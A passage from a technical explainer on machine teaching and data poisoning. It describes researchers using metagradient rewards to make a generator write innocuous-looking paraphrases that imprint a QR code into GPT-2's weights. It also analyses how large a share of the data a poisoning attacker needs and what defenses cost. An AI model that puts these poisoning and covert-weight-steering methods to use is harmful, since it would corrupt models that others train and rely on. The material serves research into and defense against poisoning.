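- On DataComp-small, a contest in selecting images with captions for training, their selection beat the previous best by about as much as the previous best had beaten unfiltered data.
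- Their selection of instruction data raised a two-billion-parameter model's score from 35.2% to 36.7% on a reasoning test and from 41.2% to 42.5% on a knowledge test, compared with training on all the data.
- Fifty metagradient steps found a step-size schedule as good as the best of more than 1,000 that they tried by grid search.
- By altering 2.5% of the training images, they cut an image classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The same images still cut the accuracy of an unmodified learner from 92.8% to 82.6%.

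### Writing a pattern into GPT-2

Pixels can change by small amounts, but words can't, so a metagradient can't edit a text directly. Thrush and colleagues use it as a reward instead. Their method, the *dataset policy gradient*, trains a second language model, the generator, by reinforcement learning. For the weight experiments, each round had four steps:

1. The generator, a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, paraphrases Wikipedia articles, writing four versions of each.
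2. A fresh copy of GPT-2 trains on these texts.
3. Each text receives a reward equal to minus its metagradient, which is the rate at which J would fall if that text counted slightly more.
4. The generator becomes more likely to write texts like those that scored above average for their article.

After the last round, a new copy of GPT-2 trains on the generator's output in the ordinary way, with every text weighted equally.

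Using J itself as the reward would be simpler, but each training run would then give one reward for a whole dataset, without showing which texts had helped. Thrush and colleagues estimate that this could take thousands of times as much computation as ordinary reinforcement learning. Their tests of this approach on a smaller pattern failed.

For the QR code, they chose a 21-by-21 patch of GPT-2's output weights, which turn its internal state into scores for the next word. Each weight had to increase or decrease during training, depending on whether its square in the code was light or dark. If y is the wanted direction, 1 or −1, and Δ is the change in the weight, J is the average over the patch of

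ln(1 + e^(−20yΔ)).

GPT-2 trained for 96 steps in each round, on 1,024 texts per step. Over 200 rounds, the generator wrote almost 20 million texts. Training on the final set of 98,304 texts changed the patch in a pattern that scans as a QR code. QR codes include error correction, so the pattern could scan even if some squares were wrong. Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment only once and didn't test the generator on unseen articles while training it.

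The code appears only in the tiny differences between the trained and original weights. Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate η per step. Here η was 0.000005, so no weight in the patch could move by more than about 0.0005. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common for large models, neighboring values around 0.1 are also about 0.0005 apart, so rounding the trained weights to this format could erase much of the pattern.

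### Fewer steps and a different optimizer

Thrush and colleagues could run more tests with a smaller pattern. They tried to write the number 67 as a 6-by-7 image, which fixes the direction of 42 weights. A random set of directions would match it about once in 4.4 trillion tries. They computed the metagradients through 96, 8 or 1 training steps and adjusted the number of rounds so that the generator always wrote about 3.9 million texts in total. They tested every generator by training GPT-2 for 96 steps on paraphrases of unseen articles.

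Only the generator trained with Adam and 96-step metagradients produced a perfect image. Its first run came close, and its second, which used a different random sample of articles, succeeded. The 8-step and 1-step versions left some squares wrong. Thrush and colleagues describe the link between the number of steps and the final result as weak, though more steps generally made the results more stable. In a related experiment that aimed to shrink the whole matrix of output weights, the 1-step version stopped improving early.

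The successful generator's texts still looked like paraphrases, apart from a few stray words, and a fresh random sample of them was enough to write the image. The image therefore comes from a slight bias in the generator's texts, which adds up over nearly 100,000 of them. Unlike a time-optimal sequence, it doesn't depend on using exact examples in an exact order.

Thrush and colleagues couldn't write the pattern using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even after tuning its step size. They conclude that including Adam in the metagradient is essential. But in the weight experiments they used the same optimizer for the metagradient and the final training run, so switching to SGD changed both. The failure shows that they couldn't steer an SGD learner this way, but it doesn't show that SGD metagradients are useless for teaching an Adam learner.

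They did separate the two in an experiment with a different goal, lowering Llama's loss on stories in another language. Although the generator's instructions and articles were in English and never mentioned translation, it began to write in the target language with Adam, but not with plain gradient descent. Both sets of texts still helped when a model trained on them with Adam. For Spanish, the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, fell from 204 to 31 with the texts generated using Adam and to 54 with those generated using plain gradient descent.

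The way Adam scales its steps may explain its advantage in writing patterns, though the experiments don't test this. If g is the gradient of one weight in the first batch, Adam moves that weight by about

ηg/√(g² + 10⁻⁹)

in the opposite direction. A small change in g matters most when g is close to zero, and about a thousand times less once g is ten times the square root of 10⁻⁹. The metagradient therefore favors texts that affect weights whose direction is still undecided. With plain gradient descent, a change in g has the same effect whatever the size of g. The generator can then keep lowering J by pushing weights that already move the right way, and J does little to prevent this, because for changes this small it is almost a straight line.

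### What the approximation theorem covers

The ideal way to improve the generator would be to follow the gradient of the average J over all the datasets it might write. Thrush and colleagues prove that the update from individual rewards is close to this ideal. If each training step uses B texts, the error is at most a constant times

η^(1/4)/√B + √(ηT).

The approximation is therefore good when batches are large and the target model trains briefly with small steps. For the QR code, the two terms are about 0.0015 and 0.022, but the constant is unknown, so we can't calculate the actual error from them.

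The theorem assumes that the target model learns by plain stochastic gradient descent on a convex, smooth loss with bounded slope, and that the gradients vary across texts in every direction of weight space. It also assumes that J is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly with the weights, and that the generator's probabilities change smoothly with its own parameters. GPT-2's loss isn't convex, and the successful experiments used Adam, which the proof doesn't cover. Plain stochastic gradient descent failed to write the pattern. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam.

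Even where its conditions hold, the theorem concerns only the direction of each update. It doesn't guarantee that the generator will find texts that produce a given pattern in the weights, or that such texts exist.

### How far this is from a full target model

Unlike the minimum-time problem, these experiments fixed T at 96 and constrained only the direction in which 42 or 441 weights moved, leaving all other weights free. They show that 96 steps can be enough for fine control over a small part of the model, but they give no bound on the time needed to reach a complete target model.

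A simple count shows how much harder the full problem is. The generator's texts have at most 128 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so each can carry at most about 2,200 bits. One text could therefore, in principle, hold the QR code's 441 bits. All 98,304 texts together carry at most about 214 million bits, or 1.7 for each of GPT-2's weights. To be able to produce every possible pattern of directions in which the weights move, the teacher would need at least 57 steps of 1,024 such texts. Setting each weight to 8-bit precision would take at least 450 steps. Nothing suggests that a real learner comes close to these limits.

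The count of 96 steps also excludes the teacher's practice. The teacher rehearsed the QR code 200 times on copies of GPT-2, each starting from the same weights, so it had the full knowledge that the minimum-time problem assumes. Thrush and colleagues tested the weight patterns only on GPT-2 with those starting weights. Texts designed to change behavior depended less on the specific model. The Spanish texts made for one version of Llama 3.2 also lowered the perplexity of another version, from 163 to 20.

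Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to match a complete target. Given a language model's weights before and after fine-tuning, they searched for public texts that would produce the same change. Their method adds texts one at a time so that the combined gradient step points from the first model towards the second. This is close to the greedy teacher's rule for small steps, but it takes gradients at the original model and at points on the straight line to the target, instead of along the learner's actual path.

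Training on the selected texts reproduced much of the target model's behavior. For a classifier of news articles, Morris and colleagues chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and had the target model label them. Training on these gave 80% accuracy, against 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the target model. On a task with 14 classes, training on the selected passages gave only 60%, against 88% for the target model. Morris and colleagues measured accuracy and perplexity, so their results don't show how close the learner's weights came to w*.

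### Splitting longer runs into segments

Replaying an entire training run for every update takes a lot of compute with large models and datasets. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, divide the run into segments, typically 5% to 10% of its length. They compute an exact metagradient within each segment, update the example weights γₙ, and continue training from where the segment ended. With 20 segments, they can update the example weights 20 times using roughly the compute of one update through the full run.

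In control terms, the co-state resets at the end of each segment, so it leaves out an example's effects on later segments. Segments of only one or a few steps made the results much worse. Looking only one step ahead also did worse in the weight-writing experiments, but in the earlier work on pre-training text, a one-step horizon kept most of the gain.

Driss and colleagues applied the method to reward models, which predict which of two answers people prefer. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 comparisons by users of a public website, and used about 6,800 expert or verified comparisons in science, mathematics and programming to set the weights. The loss on new expert or verified comparisons fell from 0.663 to 0.557.

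They also replaced the separate weight for each example with a rule that has only 4,609 adjustable numbers and computes the weight from a numerical summary of the text. They fitted the rule with the small model on 50,000 comparisons, then used it to weight a larger dataset that included about 110,000 new comparisons, which improved models with up to seven billion parameters. A rule can carry over between models of different sizes because it is meant to produce a low loss, whereas a pattern in particular model weights can't carry over in the same way because the larger model has a different set of weights.

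## What do teaching times say about an attacker who poisons the data?

A minimum teaching time is the length of the shortest attack anyone could carry out, because it assumes that the attacker knows the learner's starting model and supplies all of its training data. The teacher who wrote the QR code into GPT-2 met both conditions, but few attackers do. If clean data enter the same stream, the attacker's share of the data matters more than speed, because below a certain share the attacker can't reach the target however long the attack lasts.

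### Harm and detection

The minimum-time problem is a special case of the control problem that Zhu describes for attackers. In the general problem, the attacker weighs a running cost against a terminal cost. The running cost applies to each example and can represent the risk of detection as well as effort. The terminal cost penalizes falling short of the intended harm. It can grow with the distance from w*, or it can be zero for a set of models, such as all those that accept a particular email.

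The minimum-time problem minimizes the number of examples, regardless of how suspicious they look. With no limit on labels, the fastest attack in the first section was one example with a label of about 140.7, which even a crude filter would catch. Detection can be modeled only through the input set, where R_x and R_y can stand for what a filter lets through. This doesn't cover suspicious patterns across examples. For instance, a time-optimal sequence can give every example the same label, which might look odd even if each example passes the filter. Zhu lists additive costs as a limitation of the control view, along with the lack of a defender who responds.

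### What a proved minimum guarantees

An attacker who can't see the learner's weights, or who controls only part of the stream, has fewer options than the teacher in the minimum-time problem. If the clean examples also fall within the teacher's limits, the teacher could produce any stream this attacker can, so a proven lower bound on teaching time applies to the attacker too. The time a particular teacher takes is only an upper bound on the time the strongest attacker needs, since a better teacher may be faster.

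With η = 0.01 and both limits at 1, an attacker can move the learner from the origin to (1, 0) in about 219 examples by following the earlier path. No attacker can do it in fewer than 199, because one example can raise ‖w‖² by at most 1/199, so the defender knows the minimum to within about 10%. A teacher with honest labels needs 459 examples to come close, and a defender who relied on that figure would overestimate the minimum by more than a factor of two.

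The guarantee has two limits. First, it applies to the length of the whole stream, and the attacker may need to supply only some of those examples because clean ones may move the learner part of the way to the target. Second, it applies to only one target model, while many models may be harmful. If the attacker only needs the learner to predict 0.5 on the input (1, 0), about 69 examples are enough. The defender needs the minimum over all harmful models, which may be much smaller than the minimum for the target that seemed most likely.

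An attacker may lose little by not knowing the future data. For a stream drawn from a finite dataset, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that shrinks as 1/√n when the attacker estimates the data distribution from n clean examples. However, the bound is loose for attackers who weight future steps almost as heavily as the present one. If the attacker discounts each future step by 1%, the bound is informative only when the estimated distribution is within about 0.01 of the true one.

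### Sharing the stream with clean data

The growth bound for ‖w‖² lets us work out a simple case by hand (this is a calculation, not a published result). The learner has d weights, and the clean features have length 1 and point in every direction equally often. The clean labels are all zero, so training on clean data alone leads to w = 0. The attacker supplies a share α of the stream, with both limits at 1, and the steps are small enough that we can average their effects.

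Let r be the length of the model. Clean examples alone would shrink ‖w‖² at the rate 2r²/d. Once r is above ½, the attacker's examples alone could raise it at a rate of at most ½. To hold the model at length r, the attacker therefore needs

α/2 ≥ (1 − α) · 2r²/d, or r² ≤ αd/(4(1 − α)).

With 100 weights, an attacker who controls 1% of the stream can hold the model at a length of at most 0.50, and one who controls 10% at 1.67. Holding it at length 1 takes a share of at least 4/(d + 4), or about 3.8%. The same growth rates give the time needed to get there from the origin at η = 0.01:

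| Attacker's share | Longest model the attacker can hold | Examples in the stream before the model reaches length 1 | Attacker's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | Never | – |
| 4% | 1.02 | 17,300 | 690 |
| 5% | 1.15 | 7,900 | 400 |
| 10% | 1.67 | 2,700 | 270 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 447 | 223 |
| 100% | No limit | 219 | 219 |

An attacker who controls half the stream needs only slightly more examples than one who controls all of it. The number needed rises steeply as the attacker's share falls toward the threshold, and below the threshold no number is enough. The teaching time is therefore a good estimate of how many examples an attacker needs only when the attacker controls a large share of the stream.

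The threshold falls sharply as the number of weights grows. To hold the model at length 1, the attacker needs two thirds of the stream with 2 weights but only 0.04% with 10,000. This is because a clean example corrects the model only along its own features, while the attacker can push in the same direction every time.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*) prove a similar contrast between two logistic regression tasks. Their attacker may add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the easier task, the input is a single number, 1 or −1, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. In the harder task, each clean example involves only one of 10,000 weights. With probability above 0.99, the attacker can make the learner misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples.

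In the worked case, the model can grow longer without its predictions on typical inputs getting worse. The average squared prediction on clean inputs is r²/d, and the attacker can hold it no higher than α/(4(1 − α)), whatever the number of weights. When α is 10%, the typical error is at most 0.17. But on an input of length 1 that points along w, the error can be 1.67 with 100 weights and 16.7 with 10,000. More weights therefore make the learner here more vulnerable to attacks on particular inputs, but not to attacks on its average accuracy.

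### Which targets a given share can reach

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) study learners that train on a complete dataset of clean and poisoned examples. Such a learner can settle at w* only if the average gradient there is zero, so the poisoned examples must cancel the gradient of the clean ones. Lu and colleagues use this condition to derive a threshold for linear models.

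Let g be the average gradient of the clean examples at w*, and let G = w*·g, which measures how strongly the clean data push to shorten the target. Let A be the most that one poisoned example can push the other way. For squared loss, A is the largest value of (y − w*·x)(w*·x). If G is positive, the attacker's share must be at least

G/(G + A).

In the worked case, G is r²/d and A is ¼, which gives the same threshold as before. The results agree because a gradient learner in a mixed stream also settles, on average, where the two pushes cancel.

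Yet Lu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can reach any target under least squares by poisoning any positive share of the data. They don't limit the size of the examples, so A is infinite. For targets with positive G, their conclusion depends on labels being unlimited. The product (y − w*·x)(w*·x) can't exceed y²/4 however long x is, so if labels are limited to R_y, A is at most R_y²/4 even with unlimited features. Raising the label limit from 1 to 100 cuts the share needed to hold a vector of 100 weights at length 1 from 3.8% to four examples in a million.

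With logistic regression, the attacker needs a threshold share of the data even when features are unlimited. A is then only about 0.28, because an example hardly moves the learner once the learner gets it right by a wide margin. If G is negative, the clean data push to lengthen the target, and an attacker with unlimited features can again reach the target with any positive share.

Missing the target doesn't make an attack harmless. Lu and colleagues altered the weights of a trained MNIST classifier directly, which cut its accuracy from 92.4% to 21.5%, and then looked for poisoned data that would produce the altered model. For logistic regression they estimated a threshold of 1.15 poisoned examples per clean one. At that ratio the attack cost 69.7 points of accuracy, but a ratio of only 0.1 already cost 63.8. (Their estimate applies a two-class formula to ten classes. The proven threshold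 is about a quarter as large, which is still well above 0.1.)

Under a penalty on effort instead of a fixed limit, distant targets incur a larger penalty but aren't ruled out. In the work on label attacks by Margiotta and colleagues, the attacker can change labels by any amount, subject to a penalty with weight C. With large batches, a linear learner settles a fraction 1/(1 + C) of the way from the honest model to the target. If the attacker controls only a share α of each batch and doesn't adjust for the rest, the fraction becomes 1/(1 + C/α). When the target is the honest classifier with all its answers reversed, the weights move smoothly as C decreases, but accuracy collapses as soon as the learner passes the halfway point, which happens when C falls below α.

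### Bounds from both sides

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) is one of the few papers that give both an attack and a proof of how much better any other attack could be. It covers learners that minimize a convex loss on the whole dataset. The attacker knows the clean data and the training method. At each step, the attacker retrains the model and adds the poisoned example on which the retrained model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most. The surrogate teacher used the same difference in loss to estimate how useful an example is.

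After T poisoned examples, the largest remaining difference in loss is provably at most of order log(T)/T, provided that some training data could produce the target model and the loss has a suitable penalty. This is consistent with a threshold on the attacker's share of the training data, because the clean dataset has a fixed size and the attacker's share approaches 100% as T grows.

The lower bound compares the target with any rival model v. Leaving out the penalty on the weights, the attacker needs at least

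(total clean loss of w* − total clean loss of v) / (largest amount by which one example can favor w* over v)

poisoned examples. With fewer, v would still have a lower total loss than w*, and the learner would not choose w*. Every rival gives a valid bound, so Suya and colleagues try all the models that appear during the attack and keep the highest.

For a support vector machine trained on 15,682 census records, the attack used 1,866 examples to make the learner misclassify nearly everyone in one chosen group, against a lower bound of 1,667. The gap was wider for attacks on overall accuracy. Lowering the accuracy of a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s from 98.9% to 94.6% took 1,737 examples against a lower bound of 874, so an attack with about half as many examples might exist. No lower bound is given for logistic regression because the largest difference in loss couldn't be computed exactly.

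### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

Those bounds apply to a fixed dataset. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees against an attacker who watches the learner and adapts. The attacker supplies each example in the stream with probability α and tries to maximize the harm averaged over a long run.

Their theorem starts from any function F of the model. The long-run average harm can't exceed the largest value, over all models and permitted examples, of

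(harm at the current model) + (expected change in F over the next step).

In the long run, the changes in F cancel out, leaving only the harm. F plays a similar role to the remaining time V in the shortest-path problem, but any F gives a valid bound, so finding a bound doesn't require solving the full control problem.

In the worked case, take ‖w‖² as the harm and a suitable multiple of ‖w‖² as F. The long-run average of ‖w‖² is then at most

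αd/((1 − α)(2 − η)²).

At η = 0.01, this bound is 1% higher than the one from the averaged calculation, and it holds for every attacker who stays within the limits, however they adapt.

Bose and colleagues also use quadratic functions, and compute bounds on the damage an attacker can do when the learner is estimating an average or training a linear classifier. In image tasks where the attacker controlled 1% to 5% of the data, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the bound. They leave deep networks to future work.

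*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) covers neural networks. Its method encloses the reachable set in a box by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every weight during training. At each step it widens these limits to allow for the worst the attacker could do to a given number of examples per batch. If every model in the box gives the same answer for an input, no permitted attack can change that answer.

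The box is often much too large, because the method assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no real attack can achieve. Useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. On MNIST with flipped labels, the method never beat an older defense that trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes. That defense needs a different training procedure and 3,000 times the storage.

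### What defenses cost

Zhu suggests limiting how much control the attacker has over the learner. The formulas above show how much several such limits would achieve in the worked case with 100 weights:

| Change to the learner | Examples for an attacker who controls the whole stream to reach length 1 | Longest model with a 10% share | Cost to honest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (η = 0.01, both limits 1) | 219 | 1.67 | – |
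| η halved to 0.005 | 439 | 1.67 | Takes twice as long |
| Labels limited to 0.5 | 819 | 0.83 | Loses honest labels above 0.5 |
| Features limited to 0.5 | 277 | No limit | Loses every clean example |
| Gradients clipped at 0.1 | 1,000 | 3.5 | Slower while errors are large |

A smaller step size η slows the attacker and the clean data equally, so it gives the defender more time to notice an attack but doesn't change what the attacker can eventually reach. Wang and colleagues find the same dependence on η in their logistic learner. A simple attack brings that learner within ε of w* after at most C·log(‖w*‖/ε) examples, where C is roughly proportional to 1/(ηR_x) when R_x is small. Sosnin and colleagues found that a higher learning rate sped up training and made their guarantees deteriorate sooner.

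The label limit is the most effective change in the table, and in high dimensions it can be used without rejecting many clean examples. Suppose the honest model has length 1 and the attacker wants to reverse it, so that w* is its negative. The attacker needs 7.4% of the stream if labels can be as large as 1, and about 47% if they can only be as large as 0.3. Honest labels on random features typically have size 0.1, so the tighter limit rejects about one clean example in 400. It would reject many more if the model had few weights or if inputs often pointed along the honest model.

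A tight limit on feature length can help the attacker. The clean features here all have length 1, so a limit of 0.5 removes all of them and leaves only the attacker's examples. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their two examples. They also tested filters on four real datasets with 10% of the stream poisoned, and error rates were mostly lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples.

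The shape of the filter matters too. The best one in their tests measures examples only along the line between the averages of the two classes, and rejects those too far from their own class's average. According to their theory, this filter, unlike a limit on length alone, can make some targets unreachable while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean data.

Some limits on training data weaken an attack without affecting learning from clean data. Lu and colleagues' attack on the MNIST classifier relied partly on values outside the range of the clean images. When they clipped the poisoned data to that range, the loss of accuracy at a ratio of 0.1 fell from 63.8 points to 26.8.

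Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit κ, so that no example can move the model further than ηκ. An attacker who controls the whole stream then needs at least ‖w* − w0‖/(ηκ) examples, even with unlimited labels. Sosnin and colleagues need clipping for this reason when the attacker can add arbitrary examples. In their test on retinal scans, it traded ordinary accuracy for stronger guarantees. (They write of increasing κ to get stronger guarantees, but in their algorithm a larger κ means weaker clipping, so they presumably mean clipping harder.)

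In a mixed stream, clipping also weakens the effect of the clean data. When the model is far from the honest one, clean examples produce large errors and normally pull it back in proportion to them, but clipping caps that pull. In the worked case with a 10% share, the model reaches length 1 after 2,700 examples in the stream without clipping and after about 17,700 with clipping at 0.1. But clipping also lets the attacker hold the model at a length of about 3.5, up from 1.67. Clipping therefore helps a defender who expects to catch the attack early, though it may hurt one who leaves the learner running unattended.

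In the same case, a ridge penalty with weight 0.01 lowers the length of the longest model the attacker can hold the learner at from 1.67 to 1.15, but it also shrinks any model learned from clean data to half its length. Bose and colleagues balance this kind of trade-off by choosing the step size and penalty that minimize a weighted sum of the loss on clean data and a guaranteed upper bound on the harm from an attack. They use related tasks to stand in for data the learner has not yet seen.
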